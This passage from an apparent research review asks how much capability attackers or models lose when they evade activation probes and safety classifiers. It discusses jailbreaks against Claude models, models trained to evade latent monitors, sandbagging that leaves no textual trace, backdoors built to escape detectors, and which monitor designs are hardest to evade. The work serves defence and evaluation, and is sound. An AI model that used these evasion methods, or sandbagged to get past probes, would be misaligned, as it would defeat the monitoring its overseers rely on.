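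Erasing a feature is also harder than evading a probe. Erasure has to defeat any linear probe that someone might train afterwards, while the attacker only has to lower the score of the probe that is running. Evading a fixed probe may therefore damage the task less than erasure does.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model needs a fact for its task, but hiding that fact from a probe does not damage the task. The model stores the fact y twice, so that its activations are h = (y, y). The probe reads the first copy and later layers use the second, so deleting the first copy stops the probe from detecting y without affecting the task. In the cost formula, the first copy has zero curvature. A new probe trained on the altered activations would still find y in the second copy.

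Jiang found this kind of redundancy in small models trained on simple tracking tasks, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On two of the three tasks, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, and a new probe recovered the information almost perfectly. Jiang then deleted direction after direction until the information was hard or impossible to read. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, this removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%. The models' accuracy therefore depended on the information, but not on the particular direction that the first probe had read. An attacker could thus evade a fixed probe with little loss of capability, even when the behaviour depends on the feature, until the defender trains a new probe.

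### Whether probes read what models use

A probe is trained to separate two sets of examples, whether or not the model uses the difference between them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe may detect a property that is merely correlated with the intended one, or a property that later layers ignore. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), a probe's success at identifying syntax matched the model's success on the corresponding grammar test only 40% to 60% of the time.

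The standard way of fitting a probe can itself tilt the probe away from the difference between the class averages. If Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes and Σ is their covariance within each class, then under simple assumptions the direction that best separates the classes is Σ⁻¹Δμ. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Both directions separate the classes equally well, by one standard deviation. But the best probe is proportional to (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10), so it gives ten times the weight to the direction in which the averages differ less. If the task barely uses that direction, an attacker can evade the probe with little loss of capability.

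Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They gradually rotated a direction from the best probe to Δμ, and at each point measured how well it detected a concept and how strongly it steered the model. To make the steering comparable, they held its side effects on unrelated text constant. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while using Δμ as the probe gave only 0.60 to 0.89.

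For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction affected the models only 21% to 64% as strongly as steering with Δμ, which suggests that much of what the probe detected had little influence on their answers. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. So how well a probe's direction steers a model depends on the concept. Where it steers much less well than Δμ, a defender who moves the probe towards the direction that influences behaviour may have to accept more detection errors.

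A model may use a direction even when its activations vary little along it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that models spread information over many low-variance directions, and that disrupting those directions immediately changes behaviour. Only intervening on a particular direction can settle whether the model uses it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) intervened on the individual features that a probe uses. The probe was trained to distinguish true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into thousands of candidate features, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answers were to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

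When Tiwari and colleagues deleted features that ranked high for both the probe and the model, the model's answer changed for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and deleting random features changed 1%. The probe's own score shifted more when the deleted features mattered mainly to the probe (a relative shift of 0.24) than when they also mattered to the model (0.05). So in this experiment, deleting the features that moved the probe's score most changed relatively few of the model's answers. The contrast was weaker when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Deleting the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features. They also measured changed answers rather than lost skill, so the results don't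 directly show how much capability an attacker would lose.

Experiments on behaviour that matters more for safety also give mixed results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three probes for the tendency of models to give in and change their answers. Deleting the strongest probe's direction reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points, but deleting the weakest probe's direction had no effect, even though that probe detected the tendency better than chance. An undated forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, reports a similar test on refusal in Gemma 2. Deleting one version of the probe's direction made refusals slightly more common. After the author corrected for variation unrelated to refusal, deleting the direction reduced refusals by 17 points.

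Given Jiang's results, such null effects can't show that a model has no use for the feature. They are still a problem for a defender with a fixed probe, because the attacker has to suppress only the direction that this probe reads.

### Probes that depend on the text

Some probes detect words that give the behaviour away. If a system prompt tells a model to underperform, or the model writes in its reasoning that it is flattering the user, those words leave traces in the activations, which a probe may learn instead of the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested this for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

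The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, the figures were 0.51 and 0.89. An AUROC of 0.51 is hardly better than guessing, so the models could sandbag without producing the signal that the probe had learned. A probe like this one detects only a correlate of the behaviour, so a model might be able to evade it without losing capability.

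A probe trained on other examples might still find traces of unspoken sandbagging in a model's activations. The study compared detection with and without textual evidence, which shows how much the probes depended on the text. It did not test whether a model would do a difficult task equally well without writing its intentions down. Some tasks require the text. For example, a model that can plan a long attack only by reasoning in words would lose capability if it had to leave those words out.

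Other studies have found the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words, which means the probes then usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes meant to detect whether a model knows it is being tested respond mostly to the format of benchmark questions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes that separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUROC of at least 0.96 also responded to scenarios that were merely about deception.

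*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared probes with monitors that read the text of an AI agent's actions, and reports that probes can catch deception the agent never puts into words. On one set of tasks, the main probe had higher recall at a 1% false positive rate than every text monitor, for every agent tested. Part of this advantage could come from the probe reading the same text more accurately, so the result doesn't prove that the probe detects a feature the sabotage depends on.

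A probe's dependence on text also matters more for some attackers than for others. A user who wants working exploit code has to describe the target and the goal somehow, so a probe that responds to that description detects something the request needs. A model that sandbags only has to give worse answers, which it can do without writing about its reasons.

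## How much capability attackers have lost in experiments

Few researchers have measured how much capability an attacker loses by evading an activation monitor, and all of them used small models. Their results range from a clear loss in coding ability to changes too small to distinguish from zero. Anthropic has published a much larger study of attacks on its own, more capable models, but the safeguard in that study may have monitored only text, not activations.

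### Evading activation monitors

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that a model wrote less accurate database code when it evaded monitors meant to detect that code, and that accuracy fell further as the monitors covered more layers. They call this loss an "obfuscation tax" in the 2026 version of the paper.

The model had to turn a request in plain English into a query in SQL, a standard database language. Bailey and colleagues ran each query on a test database and checked whether it returned the right entries. Nearly all the outputs still contained SQL even when the model evaded monitors on every layer, so checking only for SQL would have shown almost no loss of capability.

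Accuracy fell as more layers were monitored, for all four types of monitor in the experiment. In each case the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was entirely below zero. The loss was slightly greater with monitors that read features from a sparse autoencoder, which may mean that those monitors cover more of what the model uses to write SQL. Some of the loss could come from a poor search, since it is harder to find activations that evade monitors on more layers. A better search might find activations that reduce accuracy less.

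In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found little loss on standard benchmarks when models with 2 to 9 billion parameters evaded monitors. The largest reported drop was 7.6%, on a test of reasoning about social situations, while scores on an easy science test rose slightly. For harmful text, they read samples of the model's answers, which stayed coherent and responsive. They also measured how likely the model was to produce passages they supplied, and that likelihood hardly changed. Neither check measured whether the model's own harmful answers were still accurate.

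*LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* reports changes between −3.4 and +1.7 percentage points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. These changes are relative to the ordinary version of the model, with both versions answering the questions inside the experiment's long conversation.

| Benchmark | Ordinary model (%) | Model trained to evade (%) | Change (points) | Standard error |
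|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.0 | 63.6 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 35.3 | 35.2 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 76.1 | 77.9 | +1.7 | 1.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 64.2 | 60.8 | −3.4 | 2.2 |

None of the changes is much more than 1.5 standard errors from zero, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for TriviaQA runs from about −7.7 to +0.9 points, so the data are compatible with no loss or a loss of 7 points. On about half the questions, the model was instructed to raise the monitor's score rather than lower it, so a loss that occurs only during evasion would appear at roughly half its true size.

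The choice of baseline matters here too. The ordinary model solved 83.5% of the grade-school maths problems when it received them on their own, and 76.1% inside the long conversation. An attacker who could evade the monitor only in such a conversation would drop from 83.5% to 77.9%. The published change of +1.7 points correctly measures the effect of the training, but it understates this attacker's loss because it excludes the effect of the long conversation.

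The loss on SQL and the near-absence of loss on general benchmarks are compatible because the studies measured different abilities. Bailey and colleagues tested the model on the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect, while the other two studies mostly tested general ability. Hiding traces of deception from a probe is unlikely to make a model worse at trivia, since trivia questions don't depend on the hidden feature. So an unchanged benchmark score doesn't show that the model would still deceive people, or write an exploit, as well as before.

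One explanation for the contrast is that the SQL monitors read something the model needed to write SQL. This explains it better than difficulty alone, because grade-school maths also takes several steps of reasoning and the maths score didn't fall. Another possible explanation is the difference in training. Bailey and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged in the SQL experiment, while the other two groups trained the weights, which can preserve or restore skills that evasion would otherwise damage. Running the SQL test on a model trained to evade the monitors would separate the two explanations.

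The evidence that evasion reduces an attacker's capability therefore comes from one coding task and one model, Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Writing SQL is near the limit of what such a small model can do, so a small disturbance may be enough to spoil a query. A larger model might have more ways to reach the right answer.

No published study appears to have tested monitor evasion on attack code, although cyberattacks are among the main things that activation monitors guard against. The closest is *Breaking the Code* (2025), which scored malicious code from jailbroken coding agents partly by whether it ran without errors. The rates of error-free execution ranged from about 10% for OpenAI's o1 to 42% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper describes no activation monitor, so these rates can't be used to estimate how much capability an attacker loses by evading one. Code that runs may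 also fail to do what the attacker wanted.

### Twenty-eight attacks on Claude models

For more capable models, the best measurements come from Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and tested Opus 4.6 again at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. Most of the attacks came from experienced testers who had worked against real safeguards, whereas earlier studies mainly used attacks from academic papers.

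The researchers measured capability with five multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and WMDP Bio tests biosecurity knowledge. VCT Text covers virology, ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and CloningScenarios has long problems about DNA cloning. Each pair of numbers in the table gives a model's accuracy in percent with no attack and its average accuracy under the 28 attacks. The last row averages the relative losses on the five tests.

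| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2 → 55.1 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| VCT Text | 47.9 → 32.7 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
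| ProtocolQA | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
| Average relative loss | 33.1% | 24% | 19% | 12% | 11% | 7.7% |

The average loss falls steadily as the models become more capable, from a third of their accuracy (20.4 percentage points) to less than a tenth (7.1 points). Correcting for guessing makes the difference between models larger. If we subtract the 25% that random guessing would score on four-option questions, Haiku's loss on WMDP Bio rises from 33% to 47%, while the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises only from 2.3% to 3.2%.

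Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss at maximum effort came from one test, CloningScenarios, where its relative loss was about 25%. Its loss on the other four tests averaged 3.5%. Opus lost more points on CloningScenarios than Haiku did, 24 against 18, because its accuracy without an attack had risen faster than its accuracy under attack. The unattacked scores on this test are all multiples of 1/33, so it probably has only 33 questions, each worth about 3 points. The 7.7% average is therefore uncertain. It could be nearer 4% with different tests, or well above 10% with more long problems.

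An attacker would still do better with the stronger model. Under attack, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did with no attack.

Much of the loss came from clumsy encodings of the input. Nineteen of the 28 attacks encoded the text, so the model had to decode it before working on the question. In transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined from three of the models, success at decoding correlated strongly with success at the task (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read some encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. For models more capable than Haiku, attacks without an encoding mostly caused a loss of less than 10%. The amount of text an attack added also predicted the loss well (rank correlation 0.69), and this held both for attacks that used an encoding and for those that didn't.

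So more capable models lose less capability to these attacks largely because they are better at reading disguised text. The next generation of models will plausibly lose even less to the same attacks, since current models already misread little of the text. The trend is weaker evidence about attacks that damage a model in some other way.

The capability an attacker loses can depend as much on the attack as on the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4, then among the most capable models, scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond with no attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, which are relative losses of 34% and 56%. The researchers were reluctant to treat these losses as reassuring, because the difference between them suggested that someone could find a third attack with a smaller loss.

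### Recall, reasoning and long tasks

The losses also varied by type of task. For each test, the table shows the reasoning demand, measured by how much step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy, and the relative loss under attack, averaged over all the models.

| Test | Improvement from reasoning (points) | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 1 | 12% |
| ProtocolQA | 7 | 12% |
| VCT Text | 7 | 19% |
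| CloningScenarios | 17 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 25 | 22% |

Models lost about twice as much capability on the two tests that demand the most reasoning as on the two that demand the least. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between reasoning demand and loss was 0.90. For Haiku 4.5 it was only 0.30, probably because Haiku often failed to read the question and so did badly whether or not the answer required reasoning. Five tests are too few to confirm the pattern, and they also differ in subject and length. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

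They propose, but have not tested, that coping with an attack uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an attack lowers the chance of success at each step from 99% to 97%. The chance of completing the task falls from 82% to 54%, a relative loss of about a third. For a question that takes one step, the relative loss would be only 2%.

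A preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this. An AI agent had to complete open-ended biology tasks by using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. The agent was a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse, so refusals are unlikely to explain a lower score. With no attack, it scored 58.6%. Under nine of the attacks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the attack. The same model lost between 8% and 15% on the multiple-choice tests.

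The 40% may overstate or understate what a real attacker would lose. The researchers tested each attack on only 30 tasks, and had adapted the attacks from ones meant for single questions. A determined attacker might adapt them better and lose less. On the other hand, the agent often stopped disguising its work. Depending on the encoding, between a quarter and three quarters of its turns were in plain text, which a monitor could have read. Keeping up the disguise throughout might have reduced its capability further. Even so, the result shows that a small loss on exam questions clearly doesn't guarantee a small loss on long tasks.

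### Evasion and loss in the same attack

Anthropic's deployed classifier blocks most of the 28 attacks, and an attacker would have no reason to choose one that both fails and lowers the quality of the answers. The capability losses from the attacks that get through are therefore more relevant than the averages over all 28.

Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack in the study. On the three models that Anthropic protects with the classifier, this attack evaded it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The evasion rates come from only 25 harmful prompts, and an attack with a true rate of 89% would still succeed on all 25 about one time in twenty. The exact rates are therefore imprecise, but the attack clearly evaded the classifier most of the time with little loss of accuracy.

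Zhu and colleagues compared 135 versions of the attack on Sonnet 4.5 and found no relationship between how thoroughly a version fooled the classifier and how much capability the model lost on GPQA Diamond. The correlation between the classifier's score and the capability loss was −0.07, well within what chance would produce. If evasion itself damaged the model, the versions that fooled the classifier more thoroughly should have reduced capability more. Only six versions fell in the group with the lowest classifier scores, so the comparison could have missed a small loss where evasion was strongest.

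Other attacks were much less efficient. A few that used complicated encodings evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but cut the model's accuracy by about a third. Many more made the model less capable and rarely evaded detection. A large loss of capability was therefore neither necessary for evasion nor a sign of it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on such a loss to argue that a model is safe to release unless they have measured it for the particular model, attack and task.

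That recommendation is based on one developer's models and harmless questions. The researchers assume that a model loses as much capability on harmful requests as on the harmless questions used as substitutes.

### Whether the result applies to activation monitors

Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether their classifier included an activation probe, so it's unclear how far the 2% figure applies to activation monitors. They scored each exchange with "the latest deployed Constitutional Classifier", Anthropic's name for its safeguards against help with weapons. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe in the production version for Sonnet 4.5 passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier, and the final score for those exchanges weights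 the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45.

If Zhu and colleagues tested this system, their strongest attack lost almost no capability while evading a safeguard that relied heavily on activations. But they used the same classifier for three different models, and a probe normally works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. This suggests they tested a text classifier, unless the name covers a separate probe for each model. They call it an "exchange classifier", but Anthropic has used that term for both probes and text classifiers.

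If the classifier processed only text, the capability lost by encoding inputs would be a poor guide to how much an attacker loses by evading an activation monitor, and the error could go in either direction. An encoding defeats a text classifier that can't decode it, but the monitored model has to decode the request to answer it. The model's activations may represent the harmful content as clearly as they would for a request in plain English. The attacker would have to hide that representation too, which could reduce capability more than the encoding did.

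An attacker who controls the weights doesn't need to disguise the request, so the model has nothing to decode and avoids the main source of capability loss in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The small benchmark changes in models trained to evade monitors are consistent with this. Decoding a disguised request also doesn't always expose it to a probe. Google's probe for Gemini missed newly disguised requests more often than a text classifier did, so disguising the text may be enough to evade some probes.

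The trend with model capability is even harder to apply to activation monitors. Stronger Claude models lost less mainly because they were better at reading encoded text, which has no obvious bearing on whether a model can hide a feature it is using. A larger model might lose less capability when evading a monitor because it stores the same information in more places, or lose more because it relies on more of its layers for a difficult task. The experiments on activation monitors don't show which is true, since the only one that scored the monitored task by its results used a single model with 2 billion parameters.

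Anthropic has released several more capable models since the study. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three of them, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests, but it counted successful attacks and did not measure how good the answers were. There appears to be no later measurement of capability loss for these models or for other developers' current ones. Measurements are most needed for long agentic tasks. According to Zhu and colleagues, malicious users increasingly use models for such tasks, and Opus 4.6 lost far more capability on them than on the multiple-choice tests.

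## Whether monitoring many layers makes evasion harder

Adding monitors makes evasion harder only if the new ones catch attacks that the others miss. Monitors on different layers of one model often miss the same attacks, because each layer passes most of its information on to the next. In the SQL experiment, accuracy did fall further as the monitors covered more layers, but that result comes from one task and one small model.

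### When monitors miss the same attacks

If four monitors each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 0.01% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they all miss the same attacks.

Real monitors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 5% of attacks escape every monitor, and each monitor independently misses 5.3% of the rest, so each one alone misses about 10% of attacks. Adding a second monitor cuts the share of missed attacks from 10% to 5.3%. A third cuts it to 5.01% and a fourth to 5.001%, but adding more monitors of this kind can never bring it below 5%. An attacker who learns which attacks escape every monitor can use only those and evade all the monitors every time.

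Probes on different layers are likely to miss the same attacks because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If an attacker's wording shifts the activation at layer 10 by δ, the activation at layer 11 shifts by δ plus any resulting change in what layer 11 adds. Unless a later layer cancels δ, it can lower the scores of probes on all the later layers. The effect is strongest when those probes have learned similar directions, which is plausible if the developer trained them on the same examples. *RL-Obfuscation* reports that a model that had learned to evade a monitor on one layer also became harder to detect on others.

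Each layer also adds information of its own. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) found preliminary evidence in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* that different attacks stand out at different depths. Their four models had between 28 and 48 layers. Most jailbreaks looked most unusual in the first six layers. Prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model has to process, looked most unusual between layers 9 and 25. Backdoors, which are behaviours someone has trained into a model to appear when the input contains a trigger, mostly stood out later. A monitor on one layer could therefore miss a class of attacks that a monitor on another layer would catch.

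### The price in false alarms

Four monitors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts can together flag up to 4%, or 3.9% if their false alarms are independent. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the defender must raise every threshold so that each monitor flags only 0.25%, and the monitors then miss more attacks.

The size of this loss depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve, and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up far enough that a monitor catches 90% of attacks at 1% false positives. At 0.25% false positives, it catches about 79%. If the four monitors miss attacks independently, together they still miss only 0.2%. If they all miss the same attacks, they miss 21%, about twice the 10% that a single monitor would miss at its original threshold, so adding the other three would make the protection worse.

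The limit of 0.25% is a worst case. Monitors that flag the same harmless prompts can have looser thresholds, and if their false alarms coincide completely, each can flag the full 1%. A defender can measure this overlap by counting how many harmless prompts set off at least one monitor. The overlap between missed attacks is harder to measure, because it depends on attacks that nobody has tried yet.

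### What a second probe costs the attacker

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of the cost formula shows which additional probes help. In that example, the task depended heavily on the first direction (curvature 4) and hardly at all on the second (curvature 0.01), and the attacker had to lower a probe's score by 2. The table shows what happens when the defender adds a second probe and raises the alarm if either fires.

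| Probes | Cheapest shift | Least cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) alone | (−0.01, −3.3) | 0.055 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.01, −3.3) | 0.055 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) | (−2, −0.67) | 8.0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) | (−2.8, 0.4) | 15.7 |

Adding the probe at (0.6, 0.8) doesn't make the attacker lose any more capability. The shift that evades the first probe lowers the second probe's score by 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 3.3, or about 2.7, more than enough to evade it. The defender could add a hundred probes with directions between (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the same shift would evade them all.

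The probe at (1, 0) reads only the direction that the task needs, so adding it raises the cost to about 8, the same as for that probe alone. Here, one probe on a feature that the task needs raises the cost more than any number of probes that the attacker can evade by changing the accompanying feature.

In the last row, both probes give weight to the accompanying feature, but with opposite signs. Any change in that feature that lowers one score raises the other, so the attacker has to change the needed feature instead. This might happen if developers trained the two probes on different data, for example if the harmful requests sounded mostly hostile in one set and mostly polite in the other.

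The example puts all the probes on a single activation. When the probes are on different layers, the attacker needs a single change to the wording or the weights that lowers every probe's score. The residual stream makes such a change easier to find if the layers represent the accompanying feature in similar ways.

### Averaging scores or flagging any alarm

A defender with several probes can average their scores or raise the alarm when any one of them exceeds its threshold. Averaging can lose most of the protection a good probe gives. The average of the probes at (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) is a linear probe at (0.9, 0.3), and an attacker can evade it with a capability loss of only 0.22, compared with 8 when either probe can raise the alarm. The shift with the smallest loss lowers the first probe's score by almost 4 and leaves the second's nearly unchanged, so the average still falls by 2.

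A linear probe trained on all layers at once has a similar weakness. Its score is a sum of contributions from every layer,

s = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

so a very low contribution from one layer can cancel a high one from another. Training can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the most useful layers, but it chooses the weights that best separate the training examples, which may not be the ones that are hardest to evade.

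Averaging is sometimes much better at catching ordinary attacks. The figures below show the share of attacks that each rule catches. They assume four layers whose scores are independent and normally distributed, with each rule set to flag 1% of harmless prompts in total.

| Evidence of harm | Best single layer | Average of four layers | Any of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in every layer (2 standard deviations) | 37% | 95% | 61% |
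| Strong in one layer (4 standard deviations), absent in the others | 95% | 37% | 88% |

Averaging the scores catches the most attacks when every layer contains weak evidence, because it cancels much of the random variation, but it dilutes evidence that is all in one layer. An attacker who hides the evidence in three of the four layers leaves it in only one, so the rule that performs best on ordinary attacks may be the wrong one against an attacker who adapts. Averaging also stops helping if the four layers' scores rise and fall together. It would then catch 37% of the attacks in the first row, the same as a single layer.

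The same choice arises when a monitor combines scores from different tokens. *RL-Obfuscation* found that monitors using maximum or attention pooling resisted evasion much better than monitors that averaged over tokens. In one of its experiments, a model escaped a monitor with maximum pooling every time, but its answers received the lowest possible quality score, an extreme loss of capability that left the attacker with nothing useful.

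### Accuracy with one layer and with many

On ordinary data, monitors that use every layer are about as accurate as good single-layer monitors, and sometimes better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes an all-layer probe built to work on several different models. For each input, the method joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and measures the angles between that vector and those of several hundred reference examples. The probe takes these angles as input, which are comparable between models of different sizes.

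When Bakker and Louizos trained and tested their all-layer probe on the same model, it had an AUROC of 0.949 for unsafe answers in one dataset and 0.875 in another. An ordinary linear probe, placed four fifths of the way through the model, scored 0.965 and 0.886. The all-layer probe scored higher at predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem, with 0.818 against 0.779. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using more layers, because the ordinary probe also used raw activations. But when Bakker and Louizos restricted their method to a single well-chosen layer, it did not consistently beat the all-layer version either, and the main advantage of using every layer was not having to choose one.

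Min and colleagues found that targeting the wrong layer can backfire on an attacker. Their monitor, an anomaly detector, measures how unusual the change from the previous layer is at each layer, compared with 200 ordinary inputs. It then combines the results into one distance that accounts for how the layers normally vary together. If two layers have a correlation of 0.9 and both are two standard deviations above normal, the distance is about 2.1, hardly more than if the monitor checked only one layer. If one is that high and the other is normal, the distance is about 4.6. Lowering the score at only one layer can therefore make an input look more suspicious.

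Min and colleagues compared this detector with a version that used only the third-from-last layer. They tested both on 14 combinations of backdoor and task for each model.

| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
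| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

The all-layer version was clearly better on only one of the four models, the smaller Qwen, where one backdoor got past the single-layer version 70% of the time but never got past the all-layer version, because the evidence was in the middle of the network. On Llama 3, the single-layer version did better against one backdoor. It missed 0.5% of the attacks, while the all-layer version missed 30%, probably because combining the layers diluted the evidence. Both versions raised far more false alarms than a busy service could accept, and the table doesn't show how many attacks they would miss at a 1% false alarm rate.

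Reading several layers can help more when the probe learns how to combine them. *Telling FIBS* compared several ways of using six layers to detect agents that were secretly working on a task the user had not asked for. On Kimi K3, averaging the scores of separate linear probes gave an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that combined the activations before scoring them reached 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs were within 0.05 of each other. Those two designs also read many tokens, while the separate probes read only one, so combining the layers may not explain the whole difference on Kimi K3.

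Anthropic's results support using every layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested a probe that joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges with people who had tried to get help with weapons, and versions that used fewer layers consistently missed more. The threshold was set so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a much stricter and more realistic limit than in the other studies.

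None of these comparisons measures how hard it is to evade the monitor on purpose. Accuracy is an average over examples that nobody chose to fool the probe, while an adaptive attacker searches for examples the probe gets wrong. Two probes can be equally accurate on ordinary prompts even if one is much harder to evade. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that caught every attack of two fixed kinds, but only 65% of attacks chosen to lower its score.

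### Results against adaptive attackers

Min and colleagues made the most direct comparison of monitoring one layer with monitoring many under attack. They simulated an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked and built backdoors to escape it. They tested three backdoors on Llama 3, increasing the pressure to evade in steps. At a level where the single-layer detector missed between 35% and 98.5% of attacks, the all-layer detector missed 15.5% with one backdoor, 2% with another and none with the third. Under the strongest pressure, the all-layer detector missed 76.5% of attacks with the third backdoor but still caught most attacks with the other two.

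Monitoring every layer therefore made evasion much harder in this experiment but did not prevent it. The attack that succeeded most under strong pressure had failed completely at the level below, so testing at only one level could have badly misrepresented the detector. Min and colleagues suggest that the other two backdoors stopped improving because hiding them further would have made them unreliable. If so, the all-layer detector reduced attackers' capability as well as catching attacks. But the success rates alone can't distinguish attacks that failed because the detector flagged them from attacks that failed because the backdoor no longer worked.

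Results from models trained to evade probes support the same conclusion. McGuinness and colleagues found that ensembles covering four or eight layers reduced evasion but did not end it. Those models lost little general ability, so the ensembles seem to have made evasion less reliable without causing the loss of capability that came with evading the SQL monitors.

Combining different kinds of monitor may help more than adding layers, if the kinds fail on different attacks. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* reports that evasion trained against one probe architecture largely failed against others. The researchers warn that this may result from their training set-up, and that a model that learned to evade monitors on its own might not have the same limitation. A defender who relies on the difference between two architectures also assumes that the attacker has prepared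 for only one of them.

A probe and a text classifier have even less in common than two probes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with the text classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging the two text classifiers, although the second text classifier took far more compute to run than the probe. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they tested it on, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights worked almost as well.

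Those were recorded attacks, so they can't show whether someone could evade both monitors on purpose. Anthropic also had people attack the complete system for about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier system without a probe. Even at the earlier rate, they would have found one or none about half the time. The trial supports the claim that the combined system is hard to break, but it doesn't show that adding the probe made it harder, because the trial was too small and the two systems protected different Claude models.

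## What anomaly detectors add to probes

A probe measures an activation in only one direction, so an attacker can lower the probe's score by shifting the activation to values that ordinary text never produces. An anomaly detector may flag those values, which can make the probe harder to evade.

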